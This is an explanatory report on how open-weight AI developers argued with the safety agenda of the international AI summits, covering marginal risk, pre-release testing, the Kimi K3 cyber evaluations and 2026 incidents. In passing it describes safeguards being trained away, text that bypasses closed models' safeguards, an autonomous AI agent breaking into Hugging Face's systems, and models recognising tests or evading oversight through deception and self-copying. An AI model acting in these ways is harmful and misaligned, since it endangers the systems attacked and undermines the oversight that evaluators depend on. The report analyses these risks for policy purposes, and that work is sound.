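# Open-weight AI developers and the safety agenda of the international AI summits

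## The summits and the meaning of an open model

The international AI summits are meetings where governments try to agree on how to handle advanced AI, with the leading AI companies attending. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The resulting texts are voluntary, but in them governments have declared which dangers of AI they take seriously, and companies have stated what they will do about them.

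How to treat AI models that anyone can download has been disputed since the first summit. The British organisers focused that summit on severe dangers from the most advanced systems. Open models are hard to fit into that agenda because their developers give up control over who uses them and for what. Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others argued that open release does more good than harm, for safety as well as for competition and research. The later summits moved in a direction that suited these organisations, but it is harder to establish whether the organisations caused the move.

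### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model calculates how likely each word, or fragment of a word, is to come next in a piece of text. The computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers stored in the model, called weights. The weights start out random. In training, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The developer then trains the model on examples of good and bad answers so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

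Most of what the developer paid for ends up in one set of numbers, the model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Whoever holds the file can run the model without repeating the training. The model's tendency to refuse some requests is stored in the same weights, so anyone able to train the model further can weaken or remove it.

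A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own computers, or a partner's, and lets customers send requests over the internet. Every request passes through machines the company controls, so its staff can log the request, screen it before the model answers, block the answer, suspend a customer who keeps asking how to culture a pathogen, and replace the model overnight if they discover a fault.

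Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall that version, monitor its use or control how people modify it. Copies on other people's machines keep working after the download page is gone, and requests to a model on a private server never reach the developer. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) points out that people can download open models and make versions with the safety mechanisms removed. They usually do this by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples that costs a small fraction of the original training.

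A developer still has some ways to limit misuse after it publishes a model's weights. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, and sue people who break it if it can find them. It can also ask hosting sites to take copies down, or publish a corrected version and hope that users switch. None of these measures stops a determined misuser who already has a copy. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company that withholds weights can still publish them later.

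The same model can reach people both as downloadable weights and through a hosted service, and governments may treat the two differently. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its models in 2025 and also offered the models through its own service. India's government restricted the Chinese-hosted service. According to Mittal, this was mainly because it did not want Indian data on Chinese servers. Someone who runs the downloaded weights on a server in India does not have to send any data to China, and in closed-door discussions Indian policymakers treated the published model as a technical asset.

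### From closed to open source

The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own or its partners' services.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. In early 2026, the Indian start-up Sarvam AI released two open-weight language models, trained on computers that the Indian government subsidised. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, alter and resell the models with few conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models is more restrictive. It lets most people use and modify the models free of charge, but it rules out some uses and requires the largest companies to seek separate permission.

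Open-source AI requires more than a downloadable model. The developer also has to release enough code and information about the training data, and grant enough legal freedom, for other people to use, study, change and share the model. Apertus is a current example. Swiss public research institutions released its weights in 2025, along with the training code and documentation of the data.

Companies often market open-weight models as "open source" while withholding the training data, code and methods. Many people in the open-source movement object that outsiders cannot fully inspect or reproduce such a model. Developers also have a legal reason to prefer a loose definition of the term, because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements.

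The weights matter most to the argument at the summits, because a developer that publishes them loses control of the model, whatever else it releases or holds back.

### Five summits and their texts

Each host has chosen its own title and theme, and governments and companies have put their names to different papers.

| Summit | Official title | Host | Main texts for governments | Main texts for companies |
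|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | No signed pledge; safety policies from six companies and a chair's statement on safety testing |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with a statement of intent on safety science; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
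| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Deadline for the safety frameworks promised in Seoul |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India | New Delhi Declaration | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Switzerland | None yet | None yet |

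The number of governments endorsing the summits' declarations has risen and fallen. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration. At Seoul, only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), but 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement a day later. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, but both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsing the New Delhi text.

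Companies have signed two sets of commitments. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to develop or release a model. Four more companies joined later. The New Delhi commitments instead cover data on how people use AI and testing in more languages. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 13 signatories to these in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

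### The safety framing

"Safety" in the title of the first summit had a fairly narrow meaning. Britain convened the meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. At Bletchley, governments also included some specialised systems with harmful capabilities. Under either definition, whether a given open-weight model counts depends on the date, because a model at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it by 2026.

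The governments at Bletchley worried that people might misuse a model on purpose or lose control of one that does not do what they intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the often-repeated phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The safety framing means treating such risks as the main reason for the summits.

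The Bletchley declaration emphasised safety, but it also covered bias, privacy and help for developing countries, and it asked governments to consider regulation that is proportionate and favours innovation. The leaders at Seoul went further and placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as related goals. Yet their ministers also described the severe risks more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley. They wrote of models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and of models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

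After that, the emphasis shifted. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul text, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration, where the governments wrote of "secure and trusted" AI instead. The count is a crude measure, because the texts differ in length and purpose, and nobody can tell from it who wanted the word removed. The change may not be permanent, since the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as one of the meeting's two priorities, alongside prosperity.

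How a government judges an open model depends a good deal on which concern it puts first. If it is preoccupied with misuse and loss of control, it will ask whether the developer can cut off a dangerous user and withdraw a dangerous model, powers that an open-weight developer has given up. A government preoccupied with access for poorer countries can see the same release as a contribution.

### The parties

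The openness advocates are the companies, non-profits and researchers who argued at the summits for open models. Six of them come up repeatedly.

- Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023 and was by far the largest company in the group.
- Mistral, a Paris company that former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers started in 2023, publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others.
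- Hugging Face, a company with French founders and American headquarters, runs the best-known website for sharing open models and datasets.
- Mozilla, the American non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for an open internet.
- EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that began in 2020 as an online chat community, trains models and publishes the data and code with them.
- OpenUK, a British non-profit, represents people and businesses that work on open-source software, hardware and data.

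On the other side stood the organisations most closely associated with the safety framing.

- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps the weights of its strongest models.
- Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, does the same with Claude and calls itself a safety-focused organisation.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London and develops the closed Gemini models.
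- The British organisers were the government of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the AI Safety Institute, a state body that the government launched at Bletchley to test new models. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

These camps were never clearly divided. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the six companies that published safety policies for Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Meta and Mistral both took part in the summit's session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that company and government leaders at the session backed tests of new models before and after deployment. Meta and Mistral then signed the Seoul commitments.

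The UK government's press release for those commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes statements from the rivals. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used his to promote Llama 3 and the safety tools that Meta had released for people building on it. He called the model open source, although open-weight would have been the exact term. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, signed the commitments and said it was committed to open-sourcing its language models. Neither acknowledged a contradiction between signing the commitments and releasing models openly.

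Some developers of closed models also supported open ones. Google publishes the open-weight Gemma models alongside Gemini, and it became a core partner of Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit. Computer Weekly reported that the foundation invests in open-source tools. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025. Meta moved in the opposite direction, releasing a closed model in 2026.

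A company could also be cool towards the safety framing without campaigning for openness. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, welcomed the Seoul commitments, saying that since Bletchley the industry had "increasingly focused on the most pressing concerns". The concerns he meant were misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop, and did not include bioweapons.

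The openness advocates also differed in what they had at stake. Only Meta and Mistral, two companies with models to sell or give away, had to reconcile open release with a signed promise about severe risks. AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, and Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI and OpenUK are not among them. The commitments apply only to frontier models, which none of these four builds, so their absence does not show that they refused to sign.

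## Whether releasing model weights adds risk

At Seoul, Meta and Mistral promised to manage severe risks while continuing to publish model weights. Whether a company can do both depends on how much danger publication adds. Researchers had already set out the main positions by then. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models of the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. A few months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, answered that nobody had yet shown how much most of the dangers owed to open models. (Foundation models are general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or Llama 2.)

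The two papers agree more than the public dispute suggests. Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, while Kapoor and colleagues accepted that published weights can't be taken back. The Kapoor paper's 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla's AI company, though they wrote in their own names.

### The case for caution

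The argument for caution starts from what future models might be able to do. Seger and colleagues worried mainly about models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level, but they advised developers to assume that the next generation might reach it, because models' dangerous abilities had often surprised their developers.

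If a published model has a dangerous ability, the developer's safeguards will not contain it, because users can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Further training can also strengthen such an ability beyond what the developer measured. Seger and colleagues thought this was harder than removing a filter, since it takes suitable data, computing power and skill. Still, a safety test of the model as published does not show how dangerous a modified copy could become.

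The developer also cannot see who is misusing the model, or recall it after release. It has to find and fix faults before publishing the model, because people exploiting a fault have good reason to keep the old version when a corrected one comes out.

Open-source programmers argue that publishing ordinary software exposes its flaws to attackers but also to many people who want to fix them, and that defenders usually benefit more. Seger and colleagues agreed about ordinary software but doubted that the same would hold for very capable models. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and researchers often have no clean way to fix what they find. Even a good fix may never reach the many products that other people have built on the model.

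One model's weights can also help people attack other models. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used open models to find text that got around the safeguards of GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

The paper does not oppose open release in general. For the most capable models, it recommends alternatives such as staged release or supervised access for researchers, and it says that some of these models might become safe to publish once society has better defences. It deliberately refers to "highly capable" models rather than frontier models, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models have overtaken it. The Seoul definition, by contrast, shifts as the frontier advances.

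The weakest part of the argument is probably its assumption that withholding a model prevents much harm. Other developers can often build an equally capable model later and release it. Seger and colleagues themselves cite estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, the strongest model of mid-2020, fell from at least $4.6 million to $450,000 in a little over two years. Withholding one model therefore mostly delays public access to its capabilities, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

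### The case for openness

Openness advocates made the opposing case briefly at Bletchley, and Kapoor and colleagues developed it in detail. A large part of their case is that open weights allow outside scrutiny. Anyone with the weights can study how a model works internally and test it without asking the developer. Researchers who rely on closed models often cannot repeat an earlier experiment, because companies regularly retire old versions. But to find out where a model picked up a bias, researchers also need the training data, which many open-weight developers do not release.

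Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. Security staff can use models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues expected this use to favour defenders, because defenders have better access to the systems they protect.

The argument about power is partly about who decides what a model may do. The developer of a closed model alone decides this for all its users, while people who have the weights of an open model can set different rules. Open models may also reduce the number of products that depend on a single model and share its faults. Kapoor and colleagues saw limits to this argument. They estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, which is more than many organisations can afford, and they did not expect open release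 to reduce the power of the few companies that supply AI chips.

These benefits do not show that releasing weights is safe. Kapoor and colleagues assess safety by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. For example, if a test shows that an open model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the web, the test has not shown that the model makes an attack more likely. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. Information may also not be the main obstacle, since an attacker still has to produce and spread the pathogen.

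They proposed that anyone who claims a risk from open models should work through six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

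Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and judged six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' cybersecurity analysis. They stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not establish on its own that open models have increased the risk.

The method does not always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to software that searches for security flaws, they found that open models added little risk, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They reached the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce, even for people with no expertise. Many of these models run on a phone, and the researchers saw no good way to withdraw them.

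They also acknowledged that an analyst cannot use the method to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to assess dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The paper does not consider whether AI systems could escape human control, one of the two main worries of the governments at Bletchley.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is thin. If developers are allowed to release weights until someone demonstrates an added risk, the evidence may come only after a release that cannot be undone. But requiring them to prove first that a model is safe could prevent them from ever releasing one, because nobody can rule out every misuse.

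### Marginal risk as a difference

Marginal risk is easier to discuss as a difference between two probabilities. Let H be a particular harm within a particular period, for example a successful attack on a hospital's computers by an unskilled group within a year. Then:

Marginal risk = P(H | release) − P(H | baseline)

Here P(H | release) is the probability of the attack if the developer publishes the weights, and P(H | baseline) is its probability in the situation the analyst compares it with. The difference can be negative if the release helps hospitals more than it helps attackers.

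All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the probability of an attack is 4.0% if the developer publishes its new model.

| What attackers have without the new model (baseline) | Probability of an attack (invented) | Marginal risk of the release (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2.0% | 2.0 percentage points |
| Web search and a closed model with safeguards | 2.6% | 1.4 percentage points |
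| Both of these and the last open model | 3.5% | 0.5 percentage points |

The release is the same in every row, but its marginal risk varies by a factor of four depending on the baseline. A critic can compare the new model with web search and say it doubles the danger, while the developer can compare it with the last open model and say it raises the danger by a seventh.

Both comparisons are right because they measure different things. The comparison with web search measures what language models have added altogether, while the comparison with a guarded closed model measures what the world would gain if every model of this strength stayed closed. That scenario is realistic only if no similar open model is already available. A developer deciding about a single release should compare it with everything that will be available whatever it decides, including the most recent open model.

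Small margins add up when each new model is compared with the last open model. For example, three earlier open models might each have added half a percentage point to the probability of the attack, taking it from 2.0% to 3.5%. The new model would take it to 4.0%, and four more like it would take it to 6.0%. Each of the eight developers could truthfully report a margin of half a point. A rule that allowed any release with a margin below one point would allow all eight, although together they would have tripled the probability of the attack.

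If the others were going to publish anyway, one developer's restraint would have prevented very little, so the example doesn't show that each developer should have held back. Limiting the total risk requires a government, or a group of developers acting together, to set a level of danger that no release may exceed. The example also assumes that hospitals do nothing. If they improve their security every year, the probability of an attack may fall even though each release raises it a little. Companies have nonetheless adopted the idea of marginal risk, and Meta uses it in its own safety rules.

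Releasing weights is irreversible, which also affects the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer is 90% confident that the margin is half a point, but sees a 10% chance that its testers have missed something and the true margin is 10 points. The expected margin is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 points, almost three times the most likely figure. If the developer hosts the model, it can cut off access once it learns of the mistake and avoid much of the damage, but if it has published the weights, the extra risk lasts until defences catch up. A developer therefore has more reason to delay publishing weights when it has less confidence in its tests.

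### Tests before release

Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for the worst harms, because severe attacks are rare and researchers cannot compare the same year with and without a given model. They mostly measure what models can do and infer the risk from that.

President Joe Biden ordered the US Department of Commerce to report on open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration did so in July 2024. The agency considered marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This suited openness advocates because developers could keep publishing weights, although the agency had not found that open models were safe.

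OpenAI ran a more direct test in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers and tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with access to a web browser, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

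The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both fields, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The modified gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but Wallace and colleagues did not consider this a substantial advance.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results to ask whether an attacker could train the larger model up to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. Comparing gpt-oss only with rival open models would have allowed the slow accumulation in the worked example. The High level guards against that because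 it stays fixed when a competitor releases a new model.

The study is good evidence that this release added little risk in the two fields. OpenAI's staff could probably train the model better than most attackers could. The study also does what Seger and colleagues had asked of developers, which is to test what an attacker could turn a model into. But the company was judging its own product, and a test of biological knowledge does not directly measure the ability to carry out an attack. The result is also weak evidence about stronger models.

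Other developers have mostly not gone this far. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and closed models. Even a good comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow, because people keep modifying the model. Frontier models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release results harder to trust.

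Some researchers have tried to make the published model itself less dangerous. If a developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training, the model never learns it, and an attacker cannot recover it just by undoing the model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text on biology with dangerous uses out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, then attacked them with further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) about biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after the initial training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

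This supports the openness advocates because it weakens the claim that safeguards cannot survive publication. But the filtered models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering may also work less well against hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, takes a position between the two camps. It says open-weight models benefit research and business, especially for people with few resources. But it warns that developers cannot recall the models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse outside a monitored service is harder to prevent and trace. The report reviews existing research, so its support for these points shows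 how widely experts accept them but does not add a new measurement of marginal risk.

### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

OpenAI could defend the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was not especially strong. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a far more capable open-weight model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* advertises "frontier performance" in coding, reasoning and office work. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports the company's claim that K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable. TechInformed reported that Moonshot AI later published the weights. At two bytes per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, so few people can run it at home, but an organised group could rent computers that can.

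K3 was further behind in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never managed the most serious kind, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

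The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and was designed with a way through, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it initial access.

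K3 looks much more significant when compared with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June that had been the best open model for hacking. K3 scored 32% on the browser test, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 stopped at step 11 on average. K3 therefore clearly extended what open models could do, but it remained well short of the strongest closed models.

The evaluators turned off the safeguards around the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone planning a real attack would therefore get all of K3's ability but perhaps only part of a closed model's, so the test results overstate the closed models' lead for that person, by an amount that depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work.

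Shortly before K3's weights came out, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how many months open models lagged behind closed ones. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. It found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For the open models it tested from 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These figures cover only hacking. The institute declined to predict whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

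AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards. The gap of a few months gives a rough figure for the delay that Seger and colleagues wanted. That is not long to repair a country's computer systems, and openness advocates can reasonably say that keeping weights private achieves little if someone else publishes an equivalent so soon. But if defenders use the time well, it could matter a good deal, and the shrinking gap would be a reason for concern.

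A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times, but no government could do the same to K3 once people had copies. This also protects users, since anyone who has built a product on a closed model can lose access to the model overnight. AISI counts protection from such changes among the benefits of open models.

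Moonshot became more careful with K3's successor. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of general ability. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement described an unusual step. Moonshot had measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publication. Open-weight developers can take this precaution, but whether it lasts depends on how easily other people can train the ability back in, and nobody outside the company could check that until they had the weights.

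### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Tests like these show what a model can do in a laboratory. By the second half of 2026 there was also some evidence from real attacks.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. To work out what the intruder had done, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, which meant sending those models large numbers of real attack commands. The hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. During that analysis, none of the stolen passwords or other sensitive data in the log left its systems.

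Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission", and argued that defenders everywhere needed the same abilities as attackers. The company was more restrained in its written account. It wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

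The incident supports the claim that open models strengthen defenders, but it is one case from a company whose business depends on open models. The open model helped to analyse the intrusion, but Hugging Face did not credit it with stopping the attack. Hosting companies could also solve part of the problem by giving trusted security teams access with fewer restrictions. That would resemble the supervised access that Seger and colleagues proposed, but a team would need to arrange it before an attack and would still have to send its data outside the organisation.

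When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which model the intruder had used. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI later identified the source as its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. The attack therefore came from a closed developer's systems, and investigators used an open model to help examine it. The case shows that a developer can keep its weights private and still fail to control what its models do, though it does not show that closed models are more dangerous in general.

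Evidence for the other side came in November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined hacking software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies host. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

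This is stronger evidence of actual misuse than the papers of 2023 and 2024 had. The agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It did not find that AI had given attackers new kinds of ability, but the speed, scale and cost of the attacks had changed. Those changes can still make harm more likely, because an attacker who can try a thousand targets will find more of the badly defended ones.

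Open models differ most clearly from closed ones in cost. AISI looked at tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, the closed Claude model cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek model 28 cents. A test that only measures whether an open model can do something new would miss this difference.

Even so, the November report does not give the marginal risk of open models. Criminals also misused hosted models through the resellers, so an analyst comparing an open release with a closed one cannot assume the closed model would have caused no harm. If open models disappeared, some of these attackers would switch to resold access, some would pay more and make fewer attempts, and some would give up. The NCSC did not say how many attackers relied on open models and how many on resold access, and without those figures nobody can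 calculate how many attacks depended on published weights.

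## The challenge to the safety agenda at Bletchley Park

Governments had much less evidence than this when they first met in November 2023. The hosts at Bletchley Park were preparing for models that nobody had built, and openness advocates feared that governments would restrict open release before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

### The hosts' agenda

The UK government deliberately kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on misuse and loss of control. In its introduction to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it said it expected far more powerful models soon. It noted that even developers found it hard to predict what such models could do, and that by default a wide range of people, including hostile ones, could obtain them.

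The summit's organisers thought governments could deal with misinformation, discrimination and mass automation better through existing bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and they wanted a focused discussion among about 100 people. That was a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting, but it put openness advocates at a disadvantage. The agenda covered the main objection to open weights, that anyone can misuse them, but left out much of the case for them, which was about competition and who controls the technology.

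The word "frontier" also made some people suspicious. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had used it in July 2023 to name their new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that left existing models ungoverned. His objection fits the companies' definition better than the government's. The companies meant models that exceed the best existing ones, while the government also included models that match them, such as GPT-4.

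The UK government's background paper, *Frontier AI*, published a week before the summit, was more favourable to open models than the agenda might suggest. *Frontier AI* gave the familiar warnings about removable safeguards and undetected use, but it also called open release "essential for innovation" and for wider research into AI safety. It noted that hosted models may take less skill to use, which could make misuse easier, and that control over them is incomplete. Developers had already used answers from GPT-3.5, for example, to train Alpaca, an open model without the same safety features. The paper also warned that a few companies could come to dominate the market. It was not official policy, but it shows that the hosts knew both sides of the argument.

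The organisers also invited both sides of the debate over open models. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, the Mozilla Foundation and Stability AI, a developer of open image models, among the confirmed attendees. OpenUK is not on the list. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, made the case for open models at the AI Fringe, a programme of events held alongside the summit, arguing in part that they reduce dependence on any one company.

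### The Mozilla statement

In the week of the summit, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which became the openness advocates' main text. The statement called for openness but conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them. The signatories argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm, and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

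The statement's signatories wanted independent researchers to be able to study what AI can do and what harm it may cause. They also wanted more public scrutiny, with regulators equipped to monitor large AI systems, and easier market entry for new developers focused on responsible AI.

These requests are modest. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and they did not demand that developers publish every model or that governments exempt open models from regulation. Someone who wanted companies to hold back their most dangerous models could have signed without contradicting that view.

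The argument is weakest where it compares open models with proprietary technology. People can abuse both, but the signatories did not address the fact that a closed model's developer can cut off an abuser's access. They also argued against a more extreme position than the hosts held, since the British government's paper had not presented proprietary control as the only route to safety.

The signatories mattered at least as much as the wording. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed with his colleague Joelle Pineau. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, signed with Charles Gorintin and Cédric O, also of Mistral. Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite signed from Hugging Face, and Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron from EleutherAI.

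The French signatories from outside the companies included Anne Bouverot of the École normale supérieure, who later became France's envoy for the Paris summit, and Bruno Sportisse of INRIA, the national institute for computer science. Jean-Noël Barrot signed as minister for digital affairs. His government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the same week, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two texts. Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, also signed.

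Some of the signatories probably agreed on little else. Amba Kak's AI Now Institute campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, while Anjney Midha's employer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in them. The statement was bound to be vague about what governments should do, because people with such different views all had to be willing to sign it.

Wodecki (2023), in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*, reported about 150 signatories as the summit closed on 2 November. Five days later Mozilla counted more than 1,500, and the total on the statement's website has since reached 1,821. The final figure is good evidence of support among people who work on AI and technology policy, but most signatories added their names after the summit ended.

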